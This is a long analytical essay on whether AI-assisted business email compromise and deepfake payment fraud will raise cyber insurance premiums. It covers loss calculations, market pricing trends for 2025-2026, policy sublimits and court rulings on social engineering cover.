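Attackers are getting faster, partly because of AI. Chubb says that criminals using AI agents now compromise multiple systems within minutes, which leaves almost no time for a person to intervene. In *Voice Phishing Is Now The Second Most Common Way In* (Hinton, 2026), the security company CrowdStrike reports that one group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. That group attacked by phone and was presumably among the faster ones, but an AI model reading a stolen mailbox could work at a similar pace.

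Savings from faster detection are the most at risk. A company that finds an intruder within a day can prevent most of the damage if he needs a week to copy the useful messages. If he needs five minutes, finding him within an hour prevents very little, and the company still has to search the messages and notify people. Only software that locks the account automatically could respond in time. The 28% fall in the average BEC loss might then partly reverse. If the average returned to $37,500 while frequency rose 30%, the expected BEC loss per policy would rise from $127 to about $229, adding nearly 6% to Coalition's total.

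Speed helps a criminal much less when a business checks by phoning its supplier, because he has to wait for the business to pay. The check could still fail if busy staff make exceptions, or if the attacker avoids it by getting into the bank account, as in the bank impersonation scam. Coalition believes criminals turned to that scam because businesses and banks had become better at stopping ordinary payment fraud. Lyne and MacColl describe this kind of reaction to a lost source of income.

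Changes in how criminals move money may hurt clawbacks more than AI does. After getting into a company's account, bank impersonators often make dozens of small transfers to different accounts, sometimes 50 or more in one session. Small payments are less likely to set off a bank's alarms, and investigators then have to trace and freeze many accounts instead of one. Instant payments make recovery harder still, because the money can be gone within minutes, and a 72-hour window is then of little use. According to Mastercard's *Uniting Against Account-to-Account Fraud* (2025), a real-time payment takes seconds and cannot be reversed after processing, and the recipient can move the money on almost immediately.

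If Coalition's recovery rate fell by half, from 32% to 16%, and the average recovery stayed the same, losses would rise by about $136 per policy. This assumes that all the money no longer recovered would have reduced the insurer's costs. The increase is larger than the $112 from a 30% rise in BEC and the thefts that begin with it. A fall in recoveries could therefore raise an insurer's losses without more claims.

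### Who bears the loss, and the rare very large claim

Insurers don't pay the whole of every reported loss, because the policyholder normally bears the first part and the policy sets a maximum. In data for the US, Canada and the UK that Pain and Romanosky cite, insurers paid close to 70% of the cost of incidents at small and midsize policyholders. The broker Willis found higher shares in its analysis of 5,500 claims from 95 countries. It reported that insurance adequately covers more than 95% of the average data breach loss and 90% of the average loss that policyholders suffer directly, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Willis earns money from arranging insurance and its clients may be larger, which could account for some of the difference.

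Insurers pay a smaller share of small losses because the policyholder's deductible takes up more of them, and this changes the percentages calculated above. With a $10,000 deductible, the insurer would pay 63% of an average BEC loss and 96% of an average ransomware loss, so BEC would account for less than 7% of what the insurer pays. Coalition may be partly an exception, since most of the claims it closed in 2025 cost the policyholder nothing.

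A single year's average is also a poor guide to rare, very large losses. Pain and Romanosky report that the median loss from a cyber incident was nearly $3 million, while the most expensive tenth of incidents in 2024 averaged more than $28 million. Their figures come from publicly known incidents, which tend to be larger than a typical insurance claim, but Coalition has also had extreme cases. One policyholder claimed $6.4 million after wiring that amount to a fraudulent account, and Coalition helped recover 85% of it.

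A $6.4 million loss spread over 100,000 policies comes to $64 per policy, more than the $38 from a 30% rise in BEC. After the recovery, the cost was less than $10 per policy. An insurer that happened to avoid a few such cases in 2025, or recovered the money in time, would report a lower average loss even if its customers were no safer than before.

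## Fourth premise: larger losses mean higher premiums

In the long run an insurer has to collect more than it pays out, so larger losses must eventually raise premiums. Over a year or two, premiums follow losses much less closely. When Coalition gave its warning, cyber insurance had been getting cheaper for three years.

### How an insurer builds a premium

To set a premium, an insurer starts with the expected loss and adds its expenses, the cost of capital and a profit. The cost of capital is the return that investors want on money the insurer must keep available for a very bad year. In *Cyber insurance unpacked*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Currat, Perry and Yong (2026) list this as one of four methods that insurers use for cyber. They warn that it probably underestimates how often cyber losses occur together.

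An insurer that wants claims to take up 60% of its premiums divides the expected loss by 0.60. With the $1,786 calculated from Coalition's 2025 claims, this gives:

$1,786 / 0.60 = $2,977

The 60% target loss ratio is an assumption, so this example does not show Coalition's actual price. If BEC and the thefts that begin with it rose by 30%, the expected loss would rise by 6.2%, and the insurer would have to add about $186 to the premium to keep its target. If competition forced it to cut the price by 10% instead, its loss ratio would rise to about 71%.

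| | Starting point | Losses up 6.2%, price follows | Losses up 6.2%, price cut by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1,786 | $1,898 | $1,898 |
| Premium | $2,977 | $3,163 | $2,679 |
| Loss ratio | 60% | 60% | 71% |
| Left for expenses, capital and profit | $1,191 | $1,265 | $781 |

After the price cut, the insurer has about a third less to cover everything except claims. Insurers track this with the combined ratio, which is claims plus expenses, divided by premiums. Above 100%, the insurer loses money on the insurance itself, though it may still earn something by investing the premiums. If expenses took 30% of the premium in this example, the combined ratio would rise from 90% to 101%.

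The same method gives an increase of about $63 if only BEC claims rise by 30%, and $778 if all FTF and ransomware claims rise by 30% as well. Few businesses would notice an extra $63 on their bill.

Currat and colleagues call the calculated price the technical premium and treat it as only one input into what a customer pays. The market price also depends on competition, how much risk insurers want to take, and the cost of reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy against their own losses. The fourth premise holds almost by definition for the technical premium, but evidence is needed to show whether it holds for the market price.

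### Rates, premiums and the size of the market

The rate is the price per unit of cover. A firm that pays $3,000 for $1 million of cover pays a rate of 0.3%. If the rate falls by 10% the next year but the firm buys $2 million of cover, it pays $5,400. Its premium has risen by 80% even though insurance has become cheaper. (In practice, the second million usually costs less than the first.) Total written premiums, the sum of what all policyholders agree to pay, can also grow this way, or because more firms buy policies.

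In the United States, cyber insurance premiums grew by nearly 11% in 2025 because the number of policies rose by about 34%, even though prices softened, according to Fitch's figures in *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026). The average premium per policy must have fallen by about 17%. Some of that fall probably came from new customers who bought little cover, so rates probably fell by less.

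The ratings agency AM Best found smaller growth, from $7.1 billion to $7.5 billion. Most of it came from one insurer that moved a block of business from an offshore company to an American one, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026). AM Best also found that a policy written mainly for cyber risk cost $2,287 on average, while a cyber endorsement, a small amount of cover added to another policy, cost $151. A business that replaces its endorsement with a full policy therefore adds over $2,000 to total premiums even if rates don't change. A 6.2% increase on the average full policy would be about $142.

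Total premiums can also fall without insurance getting cheaper. AM Best suggests that some large organizations now insure their cyber risk through captives, insurance companies they own to cover themselves, and American premium statistics generally leave captives out.

Worldwide, total premiums have grown in recent years even though rates fell four years in a row. Insurance Journal's *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026) cites the reinsurer Swiss Re, which puts premium growth at about 5% a year since 2022 and projects a total of $16.4 billion for 2026. The size of the market is uncertain. One account gives Munich Re's estimate for 2025 as nearly $15 billion and another gives it as more than $16 billion, a difference larger than a year's growth.

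### Falling prices in 2025 and 2026

Cyber insurance got cheaper while attacks became more common, which seems to contradict the premise. Recamara's *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* cites the insurance broker Lockton, which saw average cyber premiums fall by around 11% in 2025. Lockton counted 20% more incidents that year, according to Insurance Times (2026). Recamara also reported that Moody's, the credit rating company, ranks cyber risk among the most significant exposures companies face and expects AI to strengthen both attackers and defenders.

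Prices kept falling in early 2026, though not everywhere. Dyson (2026), writing for S&P Global, reported that American prices were close to flat in the first quarter while British rates fell by 7% on average. Serena France-Hayhurst of the broker Marsh called her British colleagues' market "a bit of a bloodbath". British midmarket customers paid 12% less, and companies with revenues of £1 billion to £5 billion paid 19% less.

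Marsh's index tracks how prices change when policies renew. In the last quarter of 2025, cyber rates fell by 7% worldwide and 3% in the United States, according to *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4 Percent in Q4 2025* (2026). Hemenway (2026) reported in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* that by the third quarter of 2026 the worldwide fall, the 13th in a row, had slowed to 4% and American rates were flat.

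Two other American sources disagree about that quarter. *Commercial Property Premium Decreases of 6.2% Drive Overall Soft Q3* (Hemenway, 2026) describes a survey in which brokers named cyber as one of nine kinds of insurance with falling premiums. *Property softening levels off as casualty diverges* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the broker Baldwin found cyber prices were firming. Each source draws on different brokers' customers, so a difference of a few percentage points is unsurprising. By the end of September, American prices had probably stopped or nearly stopped falling, but they had not clearly risen.

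Insurance Journal, citing the Swiss Re data, reports that rates fell 13% in 2025 and about 5% in 2026 up to October. That puts them about 17% below their level at the end of 2024. After a 6.2% increase, a business would still pay about 12% less than it did then for the same cover. Coalition's warning could therefore be right, in that policyholders would pay more than they otherwise would have, even if their bills stayed below those of 2024.

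More attacks don't necessarily mean larger losses, so the falling prices also don't show that insurers ignored larger losses. Coalition's expected loss per policy fell by about 17% in 2025, and an insurer with that decline could cut its prices by the same percentage and keep the same loss ratio.

The American market as a whole did less well. AM Best put its loss ratio at 53% for 2025, the highest since the ransomware surge at the start of the decade, and Fitch found an increase of 5 percentage points. If the ratio was about 48% the year before, an 11% fall in prices would have raised it to about 54% (48 / 0.89). Lower premiums could therefore explain the whole increase without any growth in losses per policy. The calculation is rough, since price cuts take a year to reach every policy, but it makes the higher loss ratio poor evidence that cybercrime has become more expensive.

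All these price figures end in September 2026, the month Britain's cybersecurity agency began to see a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, so they could not reflect the later shortage of investigators. On 30 November, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) reported that companies that help businesses after a break-in were refusing new victims. Guy Segal of the Israeli firm Sygnia realized that it had reached its limit when a client in Asia reported a breach on 29 October. If investigators remain scarce, they can charge more and intruders will stay in systems longer, so claims could become more expensive as well as more frequent.

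### Why insurers kept cutting prices

Cyber insurance has been profitable, which attracts competitors. An insurer with a loss ratio of 53% and expenses at 30% of premiums, as in the example, could cut its prices by about 24% before its combined ratio reached 100%. Its investors would object well before that, but the margin helps explain why insurers kept cutting prices despite a few more claims.

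S&P Global Ratings' mid-2026 analysis, *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, gives several reasons why the profits lasted. Businesses detected attacks faster and spent more on security, and insurers insisted on strong precautions. Insurers also withdrew from unprofitable groups of customers or charged them more, while competing for the rest. Rates can therefore rise for some businesses even when the average falls.

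Capital was also plentiful. For commercial insurance in general, Marsh pointed to strong financial results, favorable reinsurance terms, new insurers and more capacity from managing general agents, the type of firm that Coalition started as. It added that a quiet American hurricane season had helped to keep competition high. Capital not spent on storm damage is available for other kinds of insurance, so good weather can make cyber cover cheaper without any change in cybercrime, and a severe storm season could make it more expensive. The price of cyber insurance is therefore a noisy measure of the threat, and would remain one if prices began to rise.

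France-Hayhurst told Dyson that insurers competed especially hard for first-time buyers. Fitch worries about "naive capacity", its term for new entrants that expand quickly without enough experience of claims. Such a firm can win customers because it underestimates their claims and charges less, and more careful rivals then have to match its price or lose business.

Finally, prices follow claims with a delay, and some claims take years to settle. AM Best found that third-party claims, in which outsiders such as customers demand compensation, rose by 30% in the American market in 2025. These lawsuits often last longer than the policy year, so the 53% loss ratio may still rise. Carlo Ramadoro of Lockton described prices as "nearing the lower end of sustainability" because claims from earlier years were reducing insurers' profits.

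### The price rises of 2020 to 2022

Larger losses have raised cyber premiums before. According to S&P Global, the market hardened sharply in 2020 and 2021, when ransomware attacks became more frequent and expensive. In a hard market, insurers charge high prices and choose customers carefully. Ramadoro recalled that rates doubled "overnight" at the turn of the decade. Insurers compete on price in a soft market, such as that of 2023 to 2026.

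Total premiums grew at the same time. The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, reports that domestic insurers' premiums grew 75.3% in 2021. That figure reflects both higher prices and more cover, so it doesn't measure how much rates rose. By 2023 total premiums had stopped growing, and in 2024 they fell by 2.3%.

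Price increases faded over about two years. Insurance Insider's *Cyber rate increases moderating 'significantly'* reports that Moody's measured a rise of 11% in one first quarter, apparently that of 2023, after increases in the mid to high double digits a year earlier. Rates in Marsh's index began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, but France-Hayhurst said in 2026 that prices were still above their pre-2019 levels.

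This episode is good evidence that larger losses can raise premiums, and that prices can rise quickly once insurers lose money. But ransomware claims became both more frequent and more severe, and they cost much more than BEC claims. If the loss ratio stays constant, premiums double only when expected losses double. On Coalition's 2025 figures, BEC alone could double expected losses only if its cost per policy rose about 15-fold, from $127 to about $1,913.

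Later events suggest that more attacks do not necessarily lead to higher prices. Ransomware attacks worldwide rose by more than 30% in 2025, to 7,419, and AM Best's source estimates that it was the third record year in a row. Yet rates fell for most of those three years. Insurers raised prices in 2020 and 2021 because they were paying out more than they had planned for, and a record number of attacks did not have the same effect when many victims could restore their systems without paying a ransom.

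### What could turn the market

A sustained rise in claims would put the most direct pressure on prices. David Warr of the insurer QBE told Dyson that his company was comfortable with prices in mid-2026 but was definitely seeing more frequent claims. He would expect the market to respond if this continued, with insurers raising prices in the industries where attacks increased and not for everyone at once. A builder or property company that pays large invoices by email could then face a higher premium while the average rate stayed flat.

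The insurer Travelers received claims for BEC and financial fraud 57% more frequently in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025 (Hemenway, 2026, *AI Accelerates Cyber Threat Landscape, Poses New Risks for Insurers and Businesses*). These now make up about half of its cyber claims. If the frequency of its other cyber claims stayed level, the overall frequency rose by about 22%.

This is the best independent support for Coalition's claim that email crime is increasing, and it covers months that Coalition's annual report does not. But it doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Christine Mapes of Travelers described changes in criminals' methods, such as stealing the tokens that keep a user logged in, which they can do with ordinary software.

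An increase of this size would noticeably affect premiums if it included stolen payments. If BEC and FTF both became 57% more frequent among Coalition's customers, with average losses unchanged, the expected loss would rise by about $410 per policy, or 23%. At a 60% loss ratio, the premium would have to rise by about $683. That is almost four times the $186 in the earlier example, mostly because this calculation includes all thefts, not just those that begin in a mailbox.

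Premiums could rise much faster if a single event caused claims on many policies at once, which insurers call accumulation risk. Most kinds of insurance are less exposed to this risk because, for example, one customer's fire rarely spreads to thousands of others. But businesses that share a cloud provider or a widely used program can all suffer from the same failure.

This risk is expensive to insure because a rare event can add more to the premium through the cost of capital than through expected claims. Suppose an insurer has 100,000 policies, and once in 50 years an event produces claims of $100,000 on 5% of them. The event costs $500 million, which averages $10 million a year, or $100 per policy. But the insurer needs the full $500 million to be available in any year. If investors want an extra 10% a year for putting that money at risk, the capital costs $50 million a year, or $500 per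 policy. Reinsurance and limits on cover reduce this cost, but a scare that made investors think the event twice as likely could still raise prices before anyone filed a claim.

Email fraud carries little of this risk. Customers of the phishing service EvilTokens got into more than 10,000 organizations, an unusually high number for a single criminal operation. If all of them had been insured, 30% had lost a payment and all losses had matched Coalition's averages, insurers would have paid about $525 million, or 3.5% of a year's cyber premiums worldwide. The true cost to insurers was probably far lower, since Swiss Re estimates that only 10% to 20% of small and midsize businesses have cyber insurance. AI could cause a much larger event by helping criminals exploit a flaw in widely used software, but Coalition's warning is about a different route to higher premiums.

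More expensive reinsurance would also push prices up. Insurers pass an unusually large share of their cyber risk to reinsurers, most often through a quota share, in which the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of both the premiums and the claims. A reinsurer with a 50% share pays half of every extra BEC claim, so a rise in frequency affects it as quickly as it affects the insurer. S&P Global Ratings expects reinsurers to play a central part in when prices change direction. In mid-2026 they still had ample capacity and were offering slightly easier terms.

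Insurers can also pass some of their risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, which pay the insurer if a specified disaster occurs. These bonds do little to cover email fraud, because investors in cyber bonds mostly want to cover rare, extreme events rather than frequent small claims. Insurers and reinsurers would have to absorb the losses from a lasting increase in BEC themselves or charge higher premiums.

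Regulators and rating agencies can make insurers charge more even when competition pushes prices down. An insurer that prices its policies too low may run out of money to pay claims, so supervisors test whether it could survive a disaster. Currat and colleagues describe a British test in 2022 with three scenarios: a cloud outage, a mass theft of data and a widespread ransomware attack. They write that supervisors may expect such tests to affect insurers' prices and how much cover they sell. None of the three scenarios involves email fraud, so this pressure would mostly come from accumulation risk. Rating agencies weren't putting much pressure on insurers in 2026. Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026) reports that AM Best kept its outlook for the sector at "stable", though the agency thought a rapid increase in claims could raise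 prices noticeably.

### Forecasts and what happened

The research company Forrester made the best-known forecast of growth, predicting in autumn 2025 that written cyber premiums would rise by 15% in 2026. Rohit Makhijani, one of its analysts, argued in Insurance Journal's *Forrester* (2025) that companies using AI have more for attackers to target, and compared them to the owner of a bigger house who needs more insurance. He also mentioned criminals' use of AI. Most of his argument is about how much cover businesses will buy, not the price of a given amount of cover.

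Forrester's figure of 15% growth looks too high. Swiss Re projects a market of $16.4 billion for 2026, which implies about $15.6 billion in 2025 if the market grew at Swiss Re's average of 5%. Growth of 15% from that base would have brought the total to about $18 billion. Even from a base of $15 billion, 15% growth would give $17.3 billion, which is more than Swiss Re projects for 2027. Full figures for 2026 will come later, but they won't show whether Coalition's warning was right, because it concerns price, not total premiums.

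S&P Global Ratings' forecast is closer to Coalition's warning because it covers rates and combined ratios. In one scenario, insurers raise rates gradually and keep their combined ratios below 100%. In the other, they keep prices too low for another year or two, lose money and then raise premiums sharply, as they did in 2021. S&P considered the gradual path more likely because American rates were falling more slowly.

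| Forecast | What it predicted | Result by the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester, autumn 2025 | Written premiums up 15% in 2026 | Swiss Re's projection implies much less |
| Lockton, early 2026 | Premiums falling at least through the first half of 2026 | Right for the worldwide market, while American rates came close to flat |
| S&P Global Ratings, mid-2026 | Rates rising gradually, with combined ratios below 100% | American rates flat, no general increase yet |
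| AM Best, July 2026 | No early end to falling rates | Right worldwide, doubtful for the United States |

Lockton's forecast, reported in WatersTechnology's *Cyber insurance premiums dropped unexpectedly in 2025*, did well partly because it looked only a few months ahead. S&P Global Ratings and AM Best disagreed in the same summer about how soon prices would stop falling, and evidence from the third quarter partly supported both. Nobody has a good record of predicting when cyber insurance prices will change direction, and Coalition has not tried to give a date.

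### Whether past claims are still a guide to price

CyberCube, which sells cyber risk models to insurers, argues that AI makes past claims a poor guide to pricing. According to its April 2026 report, covered by Insurance Times (2026), insurers currently treat AI threats as a multiplier of existing risks rather than a distinct class of risk, and their underwriting and modeling methods may need fundamental changes. William Altman, who wrote the report, thinks AI shortens the time between a break-in and serious disruption. He also points out that many businesses now depend on the same few AI and cloud providers, which makes simultaneous losses more likely.

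In July, Altman made a more specific argument about prices, reported in *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn* (Snape, 2026). He said AI agents could replace the team that ransomware used to require, making small firms worth attacking. A pricing model that assumes attackers must choose their targets would then set small firms' premiums too low. Altman called the evidence "an early signal to weigh in pricing, not yet a trend of losses".

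Insurers reply that their prices are still adequate. Vanessa Leemans of Axa XL told Dyson that her company turns down customers when the price is too low. France-Hayhurst said insurers regarded claims as manageable, and that the market had grown large enough to survive some major losses. Christopher Burgess of Markel thought most insurers' cyber business was doing relatively well. He said AI had so far mainly produced better phishing and deepfakes, and that mass exploitation of software flaws had not necessarily appeared yet.

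Both sides have a commercial interest, since CyberCube sells models and insurers want to reassure customers and investors. The insurers' reply is convincing about 2025 and early 2026, when they were still making money. It doesn't really answer CyberCube, because a change in attackers' costs would make manageable claims in the past an unreliable guide to future ones. But CyberCube doesn't estimate how much higher prices should be. Currat and colleagues think it is unclear whether the shortage of good data leads insurers to charge too little or too much, since some add a margin for uncertainty while others may overlook a disaster that has never happened.

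If an insurer believes CyberCube and raises its prices by 20% but its rivals do not, customers will leave before the predicted claims arrive. Insurers therefore have reason to wait until losses appear in everyone's results, which would make prices more likely to rise suddenly than gradually. Annual policies limit the damage from waiting, because an insurer can correct a price that is too low at the next renewal. However, Marsh reports that some commercial customers have recently obtained long-term agreements, and an insurer that has promised a price for several years can't correct it so quickly.

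## How insurers can change cover instead of price

When losses rise, an insurer can keep the premium the same and cover less. It can lower a sublimit, which caps what the policy pays for one kind of loss, such as payment fraud. It can raise the deductible (called a retention in many policies), which is the first part of a loss that the policyholder bears. It can also add exclusions, which remove cover for some losses altogether, or conditions that the policyholder must meet before the insurer pays. After such a change, a business whose premium stays flat gets less cover for the same money, which can't be seen by comparing premiums alone.

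A lower sublimit can save an insurer a lot. Suppose three thefts cost $30,000, $100,000 and $293,000. Their average is $141,000, the same as Coalition's average FTF loss in 2025. Ignoring deductibles, an insurer would pay about $127,000 per theft with a $250,000 sublimit and about $77,000 with a $100,000 sublimit. At Coalition's FTF frequency of 0.42%, the lower sublimit saves $210 per policy. That is nearly twice the $112 that a 30% rise in BEC and the thefts that begin with it would add. The insurer could therefore leave the premium unchanged, and the few businesses that lost more than $100,000 would bear the cost.

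Insurers have cut this kind of cover before. Lowenstein Sandler's *Call Me Maybe* (2023), an alert by lawyers who help businesses recover money from insurers, says that around 2019 insurers often covered payment fraud up to the full policy limit. As claims multiplied, they introduced sublimits, typically $100,000 to $250,000, and later required policyholders to verify any change in payment instructions independently. The lawyers object that insurers kept charging for the cover while making it very hard to claim. The complaint is fair for a business that never noticed the new condition, but calling a supplier on a known number also prevents fraud, so the condition may reduce losses as well as shift them to policyholders.

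While prices fell, Coalition mostly broadened its cover. The American policy it introduced in April 2025 made 11 optional covers standard, including one for invoice manipulation. According to Coalition's help page for the policy, the deductible also shrinks to zero after three years without a claim for smaller businesses that fix critical weaknesses promptly. Another benefit restores the policy limit after a claim, but Coalition does not offer it to the customers most exposed to payment fraud, such as title and escrow companies and real estate lawyers, who regularly send large payments on behalf of clients.

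### Between cyber and crime insurance

Many businesses hold both a cyber policy and a crime policy, which covers stolen money and property. A fraudulent payment may not fall clearly under either. *Wire fraud exposes the gaps between cyber and crime coverage* (Snape, 2026) cites a specialist at the broker HUB who says claims can depend on who transfers the money, where it goes and how the business verifies payments.

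Which limit applies can depend on who made the transfer. *Wire fraud is not a cyber claim*, a guide from another broker, Gallagher, explains that cover for "computer fraud" may require a computer to be the direct cause of the loss, so it may not pay if an employee approved the payment. Cover for "funds transfer fraud" often applies only if the criminal sent the instruction straight to the bank. Social engineering cover best fits cases where an employee was deceived, but its sublimit is often far below the size of a typical transaction. Social engineering played a part in 71% of Coalition's FTF events, so the most common kind of theft could have the lowest limit at an insurer that separates these covers.

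When a criminal deceives a customer instead of the policyholder, cover can depend on who owned the money. Simpson Thacher's *California Appellate Court Rules That Email Impersonation Scheme Did Not Result in Direct Financial Loss Under Cyber Policy* (2024) describes a hacker who impersonated the president of Door Systems and persuaded a client to send $395,000 to the wrong account. Door Systems recovered about $160,000 and claimed the rest from its insurer. Although the company ended up without payment for its goods, the court ruled that it had not shown the "direct financial loss" its policy required, because the money sent belonged to the client. Money that a policyholder handles but does not own raises a related problem. A speaker at a panel held by CLM, an association for claims professionals, named it as one of three critical coverage issues, along with late reporting and failure to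 verify instructions.

Insurers' verification requirements vary. Under Intact Insurance's *Social Engineering Endorsement* (2020), an amendment to a crime policy, the insurer pays only if an employee verified the instruction before the transfer, through a pre-arranged call-back or another established procedure. The business must also document the check, or it could lose its claim. Other insurers let the buyer choose. PropertyCasualty360's *Fraudulent Impersonation* (2015) describes an industry form with three options: verifying every transfer, only those above a set amount, or none. AmTrust Financial's *Fraudulent Impersonation Application* lists the same options under "Rating Information", which suggests that the choice affects the premium.

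Holding both a cyber policy and a crime policy doesn't guarantee quick payment. Under a specimen policy, Coalition (2022) generally pays only what the policyholder's other insurance does not, except for breach response costs. If the crime insurer has a similar clause, the two insurers may disagree about who pays first.

The township of Cranbury, New Jersey, wired $26 million to criminals, and investigators froze two-thirds of it. Insurance Business' *Cranbury fraud leaves $8.7m hole that a $5m policy may not fill* (2026) reports that recovering the remaining $8.7 million depends on the policy's wording. Even if the insurer paid the full $5 million, the township would be $3.7 million short.

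### A claim for $190,000

Suppose a business wires $190,000 to a criminal, the amount lost in the deepfake case. Its policy has a $100,000 sublimit for payment fraud and a $10,000 deductible. If the insurer subtracts the deductible from the loss first, the remaining $180,000 is still above the sublimit, so it pays $100,000. If it applies the sublimit first and then subtracts the deductible, it pays $90,000.

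The table compares these results with what the business would receive under more generous terms from Coalition's specimen policy, and with what it would receive if it had skipped a required call-back.

| Terms | Insurer pays | Business bears |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 sublimit, $2,500 deductible | $187,500 | $2,500 |
| $100,000 sublimit, $10,000 deductible taken off first | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| The same, with the sublimit applied first | $90,000 | $100,000 |
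| $100,000 sublimit, $10,000 deductible, required call-back skipped | $0 | $190,000 |

If the business switched from the terms in the first row to those in the second at the same premium, the insurer would pay 47% less for this theft. Skipping the call-back would cost the business another $100,000, far more than a change in the order in which the insurer applies the deductible would.

Under wording like Intact's, an unanswered call would probably not count as verification. Carlton Fields' *Federal Court Rejects Computer Fraud Coverage for Social Engineering Loss* describes a chief executive who called a supplier about new bank details, left a voicemail and then paid because the invoices were due. The company's dispute with its insurer was about which limit applied, as its policy covered up to $1 million for computer fraud but only $100,000 for social engineering. The court rejected the claim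 under the larger limit.

A policy may pay only one limit even when a loss is split across several transfers. According to National Law Review's *Texas Federal Court Reinforces Single Limit for Social Engineering Loss* (2026), the building company Perry & Perry lost $874,864 in two transfers less than a minute apart. Its insurers paid $250,000, and the company argued that the second transfer entitled it to another $250,000. The court disagreed, partly because an endorsement capped the total for all cybercrime losses at $250,000.

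### Two rulings on the word "vendor"

In *Blue Compass RV, L.L.C. v. Twin City Fire Insurance Company* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered an insurance claim by a company that sells recreational vehicles. Blue Compass had sent $1,251,068 to a criminal after receiving new bank details in an email that appeared to come from its building contractor. Its crime policy had a $100,000 limit for "Deception Fraud", which included impersonation of a vendor, and excluded such fraud from other covers with limits of $2 million. The insurer paid the full $100,000 despite a $25,000 deductible, which is consistent with subtracting the deductible from the loss before applying the limit.

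Blue Compass argued that the contractor was not a vendor. The policy defined a vendor as "a business entity that sells goods or services to the Insured", and the company said it was buying a building, not services. The court held that construction work is a service in the ordinary meaning of the word, so the exclusion applied and the company received no further payment.

Star Title, a title company, wired about $181,000 to a criminal posing as a home seller's mortgage lender. According to Carlton Fields' *No Coverage Under Cybercrime Endorsement for Florida Fraudulent Wire Transfer*, its cyber policy covered a false message only if the sender claimed to be "an employee, customer, client or vendor". The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the policy did not cover the loss because the lender did not work for Star Title, buy from it or sell to it. The insurer also argued that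 Star Title had not verified the request under its internal procedures, as the policy required, but the court decided the case on who the sender claimed to be.

The two rulings are consistent, because the contractor sold work to Blue Compass and the lender sold nothing to Star Title. They also show that an apparently minor definition can cost a policyholder a large payout. If cover depends on whom the criminal impersonated, it would not matter how convincing a deepfake was. Under Star Title's wording, the deepfake case could depend on whether the chief executive of a parent organization counts as the subsidiary's "employee".

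A policy may also not cover fraud in which the criminal invents a new business relationship. Simpson Thacher's *No Coverage Under Cyber Policy For Law Firm Defrauded By Imposter* (2026) describes a law firm that took on a fake client, deposited a bad check for him and wired him most of the money before the check bounced. The firm's policy covered impersonation of someone who exchanged goods or services with the firm for a fee. A federal court in Mississippi ruled for the insurer because the real person the criminal impersonated had never been a client.

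After the Blue Compass ruling, a policyholder lawyer argued on the Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog (2026) that courts are increasingly unwilling to stretch crime policies to cover social engineering. These cases fit that view, but they are a small selection. In the Ninth Circuit case discussed earlier, however, the court sided with the policyholder on whether instructions to an employee could count as instructions to a bank.

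### Silence, explicit cover and exclusion

An insurer can write a policy that doesn't mention AI, explicitly covers certain AI losses, or excludes them. Not mentioning AI is often enough for email fraud, because a policy that covers a deceived employee's payment normally does so whether a person or a chatbot wrote the email. As noted earlier, leaving AI unmentioned is less reliable when a company's own AI agent made the payment.

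*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. For each pair, three people decided whether the insurer explicitly covered the threat, excluded it, was silent on it or had no public position. The researchers found that explicit cover varied by insurer, and that Coalition's public materials emphasized deepfakes and AI-enabled cyberattacks. They listed standard cyber and crime insurance among the older products that might cover AI losses without mentioning AI.

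The study coded insurers' public statements, including marketing, rather than their contracts. If a product page named a threat, the researchers counted the threat as explicitly covered, even though a sublimit or condition might stop the insurer from paying. They describe their count of explicit cover as an upper bound. The count can help a buyer decide which insurers to approach, but it can't predict the result of a claim.

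Coalition explicitly covers AI-related security events and automatically adds a deepfake endorsement, which pays for experts to examine a suspected fake, lawyers to get it taken down and advisers to limit damage to the policyholder's reputation. Money stolen using a deepfake comes under the ordinary cover for funds transfer fraud and social engineering. In *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* (2026), Coalition says it would cover the loss if, for example, an AI-generated voice of a finance chief tricked an employee into wiring $100,000.

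Coalition objects both to AI exclusions and to policies that don't mention AI. It argues that a blanket exclusion lets an insurer refuse a claim because an AI tool was present, even if a human mistake was the main cause, and that most modern software now includes AI. If a policy doesn't mention AI, Coalition says, a business may have to go to court to find out whether it has cover. Coalition also distinguishes between AI as a means of attack and AI as the cause of a loss. It sees a deepfake as only a new way to commit fraud, which it already covered.

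This is a good argument against excluding deepfake fraud, but it also implies that explicit AI cover adds little for stolen payments if the ordinary fraud cover already applies. Its main benefits are certainty that deepfakes are covered and help for a company whose reputation a deepfake has damaged. It doesn't raise the sublimit, so the business in the invented claim would still bear $90,000.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the American think tank CSIS, explains why other insurers exclude AI. They struggle to set a price because they can't see which models their customers run, what customers use them for or whether the controls customers describe exist. A failure in one widely used model could also cause thousands of claims at once. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, from the law firm Fenwick, gives similar reasons and adds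 that AI systems are opaque and losses from them are hard to model.

These concerns are serious for a company's own AI, but they are much weaker reasons to exclude email fraud by criminals who use AI, because insurers have years of data on stolen payments and such frauds carry little accumulation risk. CyberCube argues that insurers will fail if they treat AI as merely an extension of cyber risk. *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) gives the reason that an AI system can cause a loss without any attacker. This is compatible with Coalition's view of deepfakes, since a deepfake fraud has an attacker.

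### Whose use of AI an exclusion covers

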